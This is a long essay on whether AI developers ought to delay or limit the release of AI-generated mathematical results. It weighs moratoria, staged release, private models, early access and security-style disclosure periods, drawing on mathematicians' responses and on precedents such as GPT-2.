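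This argument relies on fewer controversial premises than the previous two, but it justifies less restraint. A company that cited everything and disclosed its methods could still publish 722 papers in a day. The duty to explain might slow it down more. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the October release called it "the beginning, not the completion". If developers had to finish explaining their results before publishing them, their speed would be limited by the number of people able and willing to write readable versions.

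Even a conscientious developer couldn't prevent all of the harm. *The Leiden Declaration*, a Substack essay about the declaration of the same name, argues that AI-generated proofs will reduce the credit human authors get, whatever developers intend, because citations in mathematics are only "first-order". Jobs, grants and promotions depend on that credit. Delaying a paper to complete its references would therefore supply the missing citations, but it wouldn't protect mathematicians' careers unless they also changed how they give credit.

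### Announcements timed for the market

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that publicity "on market timelines" leaves outsiders no time to evaluate results and distorts the reporting. Early reports tend to exaggerate the role of the tools and undervalue the people whose work made them possible. They also treat success on particular problems as a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning ability. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, a piece in Columbia News, adds that the media repeat industry publicity uncritically, which distorts what the public thinks mathematics is for.

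If rushing benefits the company but leaves the field to deal with the resulting confusion, the company should wait. Waiting would do the public little harm, because hardly anyone urgently needs a theorem in pure mathematics. If OpenAI had waited a few weeks before announcing its August results, experts might have noticed the 2016 sphere-packing paper first.

The complaint against the companies is about timing, so it isn't a good defence that a proof is equally correct whether its author wanted knowledge or customers. A more relevant defence is that academics hurry too. Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their Euler result, and Tao regretted that the medallists, who thought their own statement was urgent, hadn't had time for a more consultative process. A company that waits also risks losing priority, just as a professor does.

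Better-timed announcements wouldn't necessarily stop companies from working on open problems. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology calls the solved problems clever marketing, but says the companies are mainly interested in mathematics as training for AI. In an interview quoted in *“there's this like massive exogenous force” haunting mathematics*, he says that a model's general reasoning improves as it gets better at mathematics. If he is right, a company would keep running its models on hard problems even without the publicity. The marketing argument therefore supports delaying announcements, but gives little reason to expect companies to limit how they use their models.

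### A test for every other profession

Howlett reported that the medallists and the Association for Human Mathematics both regard mathematics as a test case. Developers are learning to do the work of other professions, and the habits they form now will probably carry over. They should start by holding back in mathematics, where doing so causes relatively little harm because a delayed theorem rarely hurts anyone. If they won't hold back there, they are unlikely to do so for a profession whose work is worth far more money.

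But mathematics is an unusual field. The Leiden Declaration itself argues that companies are drawn to it because computers can check formal proofs automatically, according to The Next Web. A social worker's decisions can't be checked that way. AI has affected biologists, Go players and game decompilers differently, which suggests that what happens to mathematicians may be a poor guide to what will happen to social workers.

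This objection is weaker when we are testing the developers. We can learn something about OpenAI in any field from whether it consults people before a large release, discloses its failures and keeps its promises. Bad behaviour would be more informative than good behaviour, though. Mathematicians have prestige that companies want, and 25 Fields Medallists can get a statement into *Le Monde*. A company might treat them well for those reasons and still ignore a profession that few journalists write about.

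### What is a year's delay worth?

All of these arguments are stronger if the damage is permanent. A developer that waits can still release its model or results later, but one that has published a proof can't make the problem unsolved again. A simple example with invented numbers shows when this makes waiting worthwhile.

Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 100 and has a 30% chance of also causing a loss of 300. Delaying it for a year would reduce both amounts by 10%.

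| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 − 0.3 × 300 | 10 |
| Wait, learn whether the release is harmful, and release only if it is harmless | 0.7 × 100 × 0.9 | 63 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 10 × 0.9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, but use the year to halve the possible loss | (100 − 0.3 × 150) × 0.9 | 49.5 |

Waiting a year is worth more than six times as much as releasing now if the developer learns in that time which case it is in. If nobody learns or prepares anything during the year, waiting is slightly worse, because the developer takes the same gamble a year later.

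With these numbers, even a small chance of learning the answer justifies the delay. If that chance is *q*, waiting is worth 9 + 54*q*, which exceeds the value of releasing now, 10, once *q* is above about 2%. But the result depends heavily on the risk. If the chance of the loss is only 10%, releasing now is worth 70, and *q* must be nearly 40% before waiting is better.

The example also shows why it matters whether the loss is permanent. Suppose the developer could release now, watch for a year and undo everything if the release proved harmful. In that case, the year would bring perhaps a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the loss, for a total of −20. The plan would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than waiting to learn. A developer can do something like this with a model offered as a service, but not with published proofs or downloadable weights.

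#### Which losses are permanent?

People can still learn from a solved problem, and Gans suggests that they pretend it is still open. When Gowers was about 11, he worked on one case of Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing that Euler had proved it over 200 years earlier. What he discovered about sequences of differences helped him when he met them again in class, but it probably helped that he didn't know the case was solved. Using solved problems also wouldn't address Tao's worry about a shortage of good open ones.

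Losing people may do more lasting damage. Tasmin says she will leave mathematics for a career less exposed to automation if working conditions deteriorate, and that the doctoral students her age she talks to overwhelmingly say the same. A field can recruit new students later only if it has jobs for them and enough experts left to teach them. Losing several cohorts in a row, unlike losing one, could therefore be irreversible.

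#### What could anyone do with the year?

Waiting gives people time to prepare, which is a more dependable reason to hold back a model than learning about its effects. Those effects are difficult to study during a complete pause, because nobody can observe them before the release. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao, in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, gave stem cell research as an example of a technology that developed slowly enough for people to debate it before it was widely used. They thought it was too late to do the same with AI, and that strict regulation would mostly stop good uses, such as scientific research, without eliminating wasteful or malicious ones. This is a serious objection to a general ban, but a weaker one to a developer delaying one batch of results.

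Tasmin intends her moratorium to give mathematicians time to agree on new norms. Meanwhile, she wants departments to set up committees on AI, universities to reward teaching and exposition more, and someone to limit how many papers each person can publish in a year. The Association for Human Mathematics has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies. These reforms could reduce the loss even if nobody learned how large it would have been without them.

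The moratorium would be hard to define. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), who uses models a lot in his research, sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but forbid it to prove Theorem A. If the rule allowed lemmas, people could assemble a theorem from them, but banning lemmas too would prevent much of the help mathematicians now find useful. Tasmin concedes that people could also break the rule in secret and that a worldwide ban is unlikely to succeed. The developer would achieve much less by waiting if a rival released the same results during the year.

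The table adds up everyone's gains and losses, but a developer that ignores the field's loss counts a benefit of 100 from releasing now and at most 90 from releasing in a year. It will release now even when waiting is better overall, unless somebody makes it bear some of the loss. A developer that does count the field's loss still has little reason to wait unless someone will use the year to learn or prepare, so it can fairly ask mathematicians what they plan to do with the time.

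## What are the arguments for releasing and letting fields adapt?

Some mathematicians don't expect to get extra time to adapt. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker compares AI to nuclear weapons, which exist whether or not anybody thinks they should. He argues that AI isn't going away, so debating whether it is good for the discipline misses the point. He would rather ask what mathematicians need to protect and how they will adapt.

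The comparison only partly supports his argument. Governments can't uninvent nuclear weapons, but they have agreed to limit tests and stockpiles. Similarly, even if AI is here to stay, a company can still choose when to release its next model and whether to run it on 4,000 open problems. People who want developers to go ahead therefore need more specific reasons than AI's permanence.

### Who has used the 2026 results?

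One argument for release is that other people can use what the models produce. The unit distance disproof is the best-documented example, because people have had since May to work with it. Of the five follow-up papers that OpenAI listed in August, two are about computing. In one, Saha, Xu and Ye study how to find the two points in a large set that are furthest apart. They show that if certain logic puzzles are as hard as commonly assumed, no program can do much better than comparing every pair once the number of coordinates grows, however slowly, with the number of points. In the other, Goh and Hatami study how much two people, one holding a point and the other a line, must tell each other to find out whether the point is on the line. Combinatorialists, who study arrangements of discrete objects, have also gained some deep results from class field theory, a part of number theory, according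 to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

All of these users are mathematicians or theoretical computer scientists. Nobody seems to have reported an engineering or medical use for any theorem that an AI model proved in 2026, although it is early to expect one. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations, but they simulate fluids approximately and can keep doing so whether or not an exact solution can break down. András Juhász points out in Proofs and Prompts that people developed large areas of pure mathematics for their beauty, and that many of the results later became useful. If those uses take decades to appear, delaying publication by a few months does very little harm.

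In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, makes a sensible distinction between two kinds of problem. He thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations for containing a fusion plasma if that led to power stations sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two, but he wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis.

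It is easier to show that the tools are useful. In *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, published in Monash Lens, a mathematician describes a search for a particular object in algebra that had occupied a group of collaborators for over two years. A colleague, Aluna Rizzoli, found it with an OpenAI model and 43 hours on a supercomputing cluster. The model had generalised an existing algorithm in a way that would have taken the group months. Idrissi has started working through years of notes on ideas he had put off. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to look for flaws in it, then reads it critically himself.

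These benefits come from giving people a model. Rizzoli needed a model he could use on his own problem, and a developer could supply one without first trying to solve thousands of other people's problems. The benefits are therefore a stronger argument for releasing models than for October's mass production of proofs.

Baker quotes Tao's reply that solving a problem too early with AI can become a net negative for mathematics, particularly if the developer hides how it was done. Someone with a released model can also solve a problem too early. But Rizzoli was working in an area he knew, with people who wanted to understand the answer. A company testing its model on 4,000 problems can't arrange that for each of them.

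### Nobody owns an open problem

The Partition Principle holds that if you divide a collection into non-overlapping groups, you never get more groups than there were things. This is obvious for finite collections, but it can fail for infinite ones without the axiom of choice, a basic assumption of most modern mathematics. The axiom implies the principle, and the set theorist Asaf Karagila is well known for his interest in whether the principle also implies the axiom. By the time he got out of bed on 7 October, three people had asked him whether he had seen OpenAI's announcement that the principle does not imply the axiom.

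Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution to the problem. At least two people asked whether he would now send one to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Karagila (2026) wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* that he would not. He also wrote that he hadn't read the model's Lean proof and didn't intend to.

Someone who offers whisky for solving a problem can withhold the prize, but publishing a problem with a prize invites strangers to try it, as with the Millennium problems. Young mathematicians depend on being free to work on a professor's favourite problem without asking. If the people who posed problems could decide who worked on them, established researchers could use that power to keep newcomers out. Juhász thinks the goal should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or models make the discoveries, and that many recent statements confuse this goal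 with mathematicians' fears for their jobs.

But people can have obligations to each other without owning anything. Although Rizzoli could have published alone, he invited the group that had been searching for two years to write a joint paper with him.

Bessis describes a counterexample. Volunteers who maintain Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, had spent years on a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Math Inc, a start-up, used what they had learned, abruptly went silent, and then announced that it had finished the formalisation. Its 200,000 lines of code pass the checker, but other people can't easily build on them until somebody reorganises them into general, reusable pieces. Nobody will get much credit for doing that now that Math Inc has the credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert on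 formal proofs, advised young people to choose "less shiny projects that are less likely to be destroyed".

The argument from ownership is a good reason not to give mathematicians a veto, but it does little to excuse a developer for not finding out who is already working on a problem. Math Inc had that information, and a developer could often get it by asking.

### Would a release end the head start?

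A private model gives the people who work for its owner an advantage over everyone else. John Hammersley, a co-founder of Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers together, worries about this in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*. He asks why researchers elsewhere should bother if private laboratories make all the discoveries. Releasing the model seems the obvious remedy.

The first round of First Proof, in which mathematicians set AI models ten research questions in February, suggests how large the advantage can be. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models proved two of the ten in the organisers' own tests. Outsiders who linked several models proved one more. Google and OpenAI solved eight between them, at least partially. Unreleased models may explain the gap, but Bessis notes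 that the companies also put an enormous amount of human effort into such projects, so the gap doesn't reflect the models alone.

OpenAI says it wants to give scientists direct access to its best tools, and in August it announced free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. If it also released the model behind the 722 manuscripts, a single researcher could afford to produce similar results. But hardly any mathematics department could pay the $6.5 million for tokens that the Navier–Stokes work required, even if it had the same model. Baker fears that access to expensive computing will decide who can do leading research.

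A developer's staff will also have the next model before anyone else does. Between 8 September and 2 December, AI models settled Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis, the invariant subspace problem and most of the October problems. If a company had released every model three months after its staff began to use it, outsiders would have missed all of that. Releasing models can shorten the head start, but it ends only if the staff agree not to use new models on open problems until everyone has them.

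### Does OpenAI need open problems for its tests?

AGMAI asked for roughly that, but OpenAI refused because it considers the tests necessary for building better tools. Open problems are good for testing because a model can't have memorised the answer.

First Proof shows that there is another way. Its organisers wrote questions that they had answered themselves but hadn't yet published. This takes so much expert labour that nobody is going to write 4,000 such questions for OpenAI. Each round had only ten questions, and *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reported that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade the second round.

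Measuring a model's success rate probably doesn't take 4,000 problems. If a model solves about 9% of the problems it tries, a random sample of 400 would measure that rate to within about three percentage points either way, and a sample of 4,000 would measure it to within one. OpenAI could have learned nearly as much about its model's success rate from a tenth of the problems and left the rest alone. A larger set does reveal more about which areas a model is good at. It also produces more theorems, which is what mathematicians are complaining about.

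Once a model has solved a mathematical problem, withholding the result does nothing for anyone's understanding. Even AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that companies release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible.

### A profession that pays in theorems

Bessis thinks mathematicians made themselves vulnerable by how they reward each other. They create new concepts and prove theorems, but the best jobs go to the people who prove the hardest theorems. This worked reasonably well for a long time because hardly anyone could solve a famous conjecture without a new idea, so a proof was good evidence of a new idea. An AI model can now prove a theorem without giving people the idea.

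He uses his own career as an example. He says his most original work was a pair of definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He became known for a later paper that used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. He once announced a theorem at the bottom of his last slide at a conference, without a written proof, hoping that some young mathematician would pick it up. He later saw that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive to do so.

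Bessis also uses the term *Overhang* for all the results that would follow if somebody connected ideas already in the literature. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions, so Bessis expects the Overhang to be gigantic and models to be very good at finding these results. He wrote this in April, and the August proof that non-sofic groups exist fits his description well.

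If he is right, holding back models would protect a system that already rewarded the wrong thing. The complaint predates the models. Bill Thurston, a Fields Medallist who died in 2012, told an anxious student, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

But the old system had advantages. Even Bessis credits it with keeping mathematics unusually meritocratic, because a committee can check whether a candidate has proved a theorem. Committees would find it much harder to agree on who has the most illuminating definitions, and candidates with famous advisers may benefit from such disagreements. The system may also be less universal than he suggests. A mathematics professor who commented on his essay didn't recognise it among colleagues, and thought researchers at elite universities felt more threatened than people who saw themselves as teachers.

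Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who uses Bessis to argue for fast releases. He says nobody can carry out such a revolution under pressure from an external timeline, and he expects students to leave and money to run out before mathematics recovers. That sounds like a reason to go more slowly, though he doesn't draw this conclusion and mainly wants mathematicians to explain to the public what they actually do. But even he overestimated how much time they had. In April he imagined a company proving the Riemann hypothesis a year later with an unreadable proof of two million lines, though he said he didn't expect this exact scenario. The real proof came after seven months and was about 17 million lines long.

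### Harder problems and more mathematicians

Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, is more optimistic. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), he attributes the models' success to their training on the entire literature and their ability to keep trying combinations of known techniques. He advises mathematicians to take on problems that need more than this, and reminds them that they choose which problems to work on.

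Avigad gives an example that he credits to Matthew Ballard. In 1853, Bernhard Riemann offered his adviser Gauss three topics for a lecture, and Gauss reportedly picked the one for which Riemann was least prepared. The lecture introduced the general idea of a manifold, and decades later Einstein relied on Riemann's approach in his theory of gravity. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful solutions. Avigad argues that such training could not have rewarded Riemann's choices, because their benefits were too diffuse and took too long to appear.

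Avigad published this on 5 October, the day before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts and weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The advice to "solve harder problems" has since become difficult to follow. Choosing good questions looks safer, since people can decide what they want to know even if a model could suggest something better. But Baker expects that AI will fairly soon be as creative as the best human mathematicians, and nobody has shown that choosing questions is an exception.

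Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, agrees with Baker about the models but concludes that we will need many more mathematicians. In Sahai (2026), *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, he imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year on one extraordinary set of ideas from an AI system. He also gives a practical reason to pay for them. If a model designed a one-terawatt fusion power plant based on new principles, a model could prove that the plant is safe, but the proof would apply only to a mathematical description of the plant. Sahai wants a "deployable intellectual reserve" of people who can judge whether that description is right before anyone builds the plant.

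The work could keep people busy. If one in ten of the 372 problems in the October release warranted a year of study by five people, understanding them would take about 185 person-years, compared with roughly 30 to check all 722 manuscripts. Sahai argues that higher productivity from AI won't let fewer people do the job, because people need time to understand anything deeply and no tool changes human biology.

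*Even more on AI and math*, an essay by a researcher who saw a model solve one of their open problems, also suggests that academia may have to grow to keep up. But a need for mathematicians doesn't create jobs unless somebody is willing to hire them, and a government worried about fusion plants might prefer engineers. Many young mathematicians may not want the work either, since more than half of the survey's respondents rejected a career consisting mainly of digestion.

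### Who is doing the adapting?

Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming among editors that journals should judge AI-assisted papers by the quality of the mathematics, not by how much of it came from AI. He agrees, but points out that hiring, tenure and prize committees will then need another way to judge ability.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that evaluators subtract everything standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if a person did it by hand. Whatever remains, such as a well-chosen problem, a decisive observation or a new concept, would count as the human contribution. Authors would also disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof.

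Guo's rule rewards the things Bessis thinks mathematicians should value, but it would be very hard on students. A first paper is often a modest calculation, and an evaluator using this rule might subtract all of it. A student could also finish a respectable thesis in June and find that a model released in September had reduced its value under the rule to almost nothing. Committees could avoid this by judging the work against the models available when the student did it, although they would need to keep access to those models.

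arXiv's limit of two submissions a month is a cruder measure. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice should be. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Ten co-authors could still submit 20 papers a month.

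The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's submission limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much free time its moderators have. She is right, and the limit does treat a brilliant third paper the same as a worthless one. But the moderators are volunteers, and before the limit they had to spend their free time keeping up with a flood of papers.

Other mathematicians are building places to handle AI-written proofs. With help from a few friends and colleagues, Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples spent about a month developing a website where people can discuss and correct such proofs, work out who deserves credit for them and eventually validate them (Trombetti, 2026, *ProofForum*). He thinks the existing publication system wasn't designed for what may be coming.

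Most of this work is unpaid. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, journals rarely pay referees, and AGMAI's members accept no money for their advice. In the first round of First Proof, OpenAI didn't know which of its own solutions were correct, and Bessis says it might never have known without the unpaid academics who checked them. OpenAI has since promised to fund workshops, but workshops don't free up referees' time. The people who do this work would also be the ones writing readable proofs and teaching students, so each new duty takes time from the others.

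Doctoral training has probably changed least. Advisers usually give students problems that known methods can solve, which are the ones models now solve first. In *Even more on AI and math*, the writer doubts that they could have handled the model's proof without spending a lot of time on related results earlier in life, and wonders whether anyone would put in that time if they could press a button and wait an hour. Baker's colleague Josephine Yu says that students need time and space to struggle, and that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation". Baker hopes universities will value good teaching and exposition more. That would help, but a thesis still normally has to contain something new.

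Some students may choose to keep struggling. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoc in India, writes that he enjoys discovering an idea for himself even if other people already know it, and enjoys it more when the idea seems new. He notices the difference when AI has done a substantial part of the work. He wants mathematicians to act now to give the next generation reasons to keep thinking.

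### Fields have adapted before

Mathematicians have coped with large changes before. Bessis points out that they rebuilt their subject on set theory about a century ago, helped to invent computers, and argued in the 1970s about whether to accept a computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. They accepted the proof. Biologists also adapted to AlphaFold, and Go players to AlphaGo.

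Those changes were mostly slower or narrower. The program for the four-colour theorem checked cases that mathematicians had worked out how to set up, and it couldn't go on to the next theorem by itself. Riemann's lecture wasn't published until 1868, and mathematicians took until the twentieth century to make the idea of a manifold fully rigorous. Felix Klein, who was starting out when the lecture appeared, remembered finding much of it dark and difficult, but he had his whole career to get used to it. In 2026, only about six months separated the disproof of the unit distance conjecture from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

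The history of a field also leaves out many of the people who dropped out of it. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title for someone who did calculations by hand. Mathematics gained enormously from the machines, but the occupation disappeared. Sahai remembers fellow undergraduates who could understand new mathematics, but more slowly than the best students. Almost all of them gave up on research. He thinks every mathematician is about to know how they felt, and he hopes the profession won't give up too.

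Waiting for a field to adapt is easier for people with permanent jobs. Baker calls AI a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career", and says that graduate students are especially at risk. He may well be right that mathematics will survive, but a student who began a doctorate in 2025 will probably be looking for work around 2030, quite possibly while hiring committees are still arguing about what should count.

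## What forms can restraint take, and what has each achieved?

A developer that wants to disrupt a field less can leave the field's open problems alone, keep its model private, give some people access before others, warn people before it publishes, or at least publish the way the field's own members do. The later options generally require less restraint. No AI company seems to have adopted the first. There is some evidence of how each of the others has worked, although much of it comes from computer security and from a 2019 language model.

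### Leaving open problems alone

AGMAI's guidelines of 29 September begin with this option. The group asks the companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". Constantin quotes its reason, that private testing "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

The request covers only models that other scientists can't use, so a developer could comply by releasing a model before trying it on open problems. Tasmin's moratorium would forbid that too. The mathematician Capucci (2026) liked the guidelines partly because they first ask companies not to do this work at all, and later say that equitable access to the best models would help mathematics more. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, says equal access is meant to prevent a hierarchical division in science worldwide.

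OpenAI in effect refused AGMAI's request to stop. In its October announcement, it credited the group's advice but did not mention the request. The Association for Human Mathematics said this ignored the "central premise" of AGMAI's position and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

Nobody knows what full restraint would achieve, but there are two partial versions. One is to test models on questions that the people who set them have already answered, like those in First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple of the questions in the first round had been open for years before the people who set them found solutions. OpenAI's internal model was therefore tested on real research problems without taking away anyone's chance to solve them first.

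This gets harder as models improve. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model in the second round, in June, answered six or seven of the ten questions. If a model's true success rate is 65%, its score on ten questions will typically vary by about one and a half either way by chance, which is too much for ranking models that are close together. The organisers would need many more questions that their authors can answer but that are too hard for a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and few people can still write such questions.

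The other version is to use only open problems that mathematicians have offered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project has a collection of these, contributed by professional mathematicians from their own research. The contributors want the problems solved, and they rate how notable a solution would be, from moderately interesting within a subfield to a major breakthrough. A developer that tested its models only on these problems would have at least one mathematician's consent for each, which is more than OpenAI is known to have had for most of its 4,000. It wouldn't have the consent of other people working on the same problem, who might not learn that it had been offered until a model solved it.

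### Keeping the model private

Every developer keeps a new model private for a while, if only to test it. OpenAI began training one on 28 August. By 21 September it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody outside the company could use it. This probably limited the number of proofs published, because only OpenAI could publish the model's work. If the model had been released, thousands of subscribers might have published their own proofs with no common standard for checking or citation. But mathematicians still lost the chance to solve those problems first.

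Keeping a model private can also be very profitable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. His team had become so much more productive that it brought some plans forward by about six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) collected this and some of OpenAI's own figures, which show that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. A company that delays releasing such a model gives up sales but gains a lead over everyone who has to wait.

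The private period may soon get longer, for reasons unrelated to mathematicians. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models can be safely released. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, which cover whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train them at all. If the companies choose internal use, they will be more cautious about misuse, and the two-tier system will become permanent. A mathematician who fears disruption would have good reason to prefer that they didn't train the models.

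Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) likes the idea but would also require developers to release the model to the public at least 90 days before using it this way.

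Patel's version would discourage developers from keeping a model private for long, which AGMAI might welcome. But both proposals restrict only the building of successors, so neither waiting period would have applied when OpenAI's model settled Navier–Stokes eight days after its training began. Protecting a field would require a similar rule for using new models on that field's problems.

### GPT-2, in four sizes

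In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a small version. It released the weights of three larger versions over the next nine months, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories generated by the three larger versions.

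| Release in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model. It had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but it didn't think this was accurate enough to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI said it hoped its experience would help developers of more powerful models.

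It is hard to say what the nine-month delay achieved. Perhaps it gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and we would expect to see no misuse in either case. The delay also did not stop two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, from publishing their own copy of the largest model in August, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI did learn from the credibility scores that the last increase in size made little difference to readers, so it could release the largest model with more confidence than it had in February.

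A developer could do something similar for mathematics by first releasing a version that solves, say, one open problem in a hundred. It could then track how many papers people submit to arXiv and how long referees take, and delay the stronger version if either rose too much. Those effects would show up within months, but the effects on students would take years to appear because enrolment and hiring respond slowly. If the developer waited for that evidence too, the model it was holding back would be long out of date.

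Staged release also depends on the developer not using the strongest version in the meantime. This hardly mattered in 2019, because OpenAI had little use for a model that could write fake news. But a company with a private model that proves theorems can use it to attract publicity throughout the delay.

### Claude Mythos Preview, for defenders first

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. According to Anthropic's announcement of the scheme, called Project Glasswing, the model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

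Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and it extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The head start may have been short, because OpenAI became concerned about Astra's skill at cyberattacks only about four months later.

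A few months can still be valuable for this. When Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Mythos. It makes sense to start with the organisations whose repairs protect the most people, even though most of them are rich companies and the choice looks unfair to a small competitor.

Early access for selected mathematicians would work less well, because it would mostly benefit the people selected. If OpenAI gave its internal model to 40 departments, their members could solve everyone else's problems first, which would add a third tier to the two-tier system. OpenAI would also have to choose the departments. Giving access problem by problem, starting with the people who have already made progress on each one, would probably do less damage. Henry Yuen, for example, could have tried the model on the quantum games theorem that he had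 half proved in 2016, and would have been unusually well placed to understand the answer. But he would have had to tell OpenAI that he was working on it, which some mathematicians would rather not do since the Buckmaster dispute.

### Ninety days for a flaw, fifteen for a theorem

People who find flaws in software have argued for decades about how long to wait before publishing them, and many have settled on fixed periods. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives the maker 90 days to produce a fix. If the maker releases one in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. A deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to do so, since the details will come out anyway. In 2021 makers took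 52 days on average to fix what Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier.

Mathematicians have had one general warning of this kind. On 21 September, 15 days before it published the October papers, OpenAI announced that its model had solved more than 100 problems. OpenAI wrote that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and led to discussions about how to inform the community so that the field could prepare and adapt. But it didn't say which problems the model had solved, so a doctoral student couldn't tell whether hers was among them and could do little with the warning.

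If the company had told her beforehand, she couldn't have fixed anything as a defender can, because the theorem would still be proved after 90 days. But a month would have been enough to write up any partial result she had and get credit for it while it was still new. Her adviser could have started looking for another topic, though a good one might have taken much longer to find. Experts could have looked for missing sources before publication, and someone could have prepared a readable account of the argument if the company had shared it in confidence.

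Announcing which problems have been solved gives competitors much of what they need. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced within a week that it has found a flaw in a particular product, while keeping the technical details private. Attackers learn fairly little from this, because a large product has many places to look. But everyone with a subscription would learn from OpenAI's list which problems a model can solve. Levent Alpöge got half of the August results from Claude within a day of hearing about them. If the list came out 90 days before the proofs, strangers would probably publish many of the proofs in the first week, so the student would lose her head start as well as her problem.

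Delay also keeps people working on problems that a machine has already solved. If an average of two people were working full time on each of the 372 problems in the October release, every month of secrecy would mean 62 person-years of such work. Tao might reply that much of this work isn't wasted, since people learn from the attempt, but most of them would surely want to know that their problem had been solved. This is a good reason for AGMAI's first principle, that companies that produce significant results should release them as soon as possible.

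A private warning would avoid some of these problems. The developer could deposit its proof with an independent repository, which would record the date and settle who was first. It could then write to the people who had published the main recent work on the problem, and make everything public 30 days later. Security researchers do much the same when they tell a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it. But a conjecture has no maker to write to, so the developer would certainly miss some of the people working on it, especially students who haven't published yet. It would also have to trust the people it told to keep the warning private.

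OpenAI has tried parts of this with the experts who checked the unit distance proof in May and with Yuen in August. But no company seems to have promised mathematicians a fixed period.

### Why Hairer agreed to advise OpenAI

The weakest form of restraint lets a developer publish anything, as long as the developer follows the field's rules. Before AGMAI could write such rules for AI companies, its members had to decide whether to talk to the companies at all.

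Hairer (2026), a Fields Medallist, gives four reasons in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. He writes that mathematicians had complained about the companies' poor scholarship and could hardly go on complaining if they refused to answer when a company asked how to do better. He also argues that ignoring the companies wouldn't make questions of credit and priority go away, and that a refusal would give OpenAI an easy publicity win by making mathematicians look like "out of touch luddites". Finally, he had signed the medallists' statement, which called on the companies to address these issues urgently, so he thought it would be hypocritical to back out when one of them got in touch.

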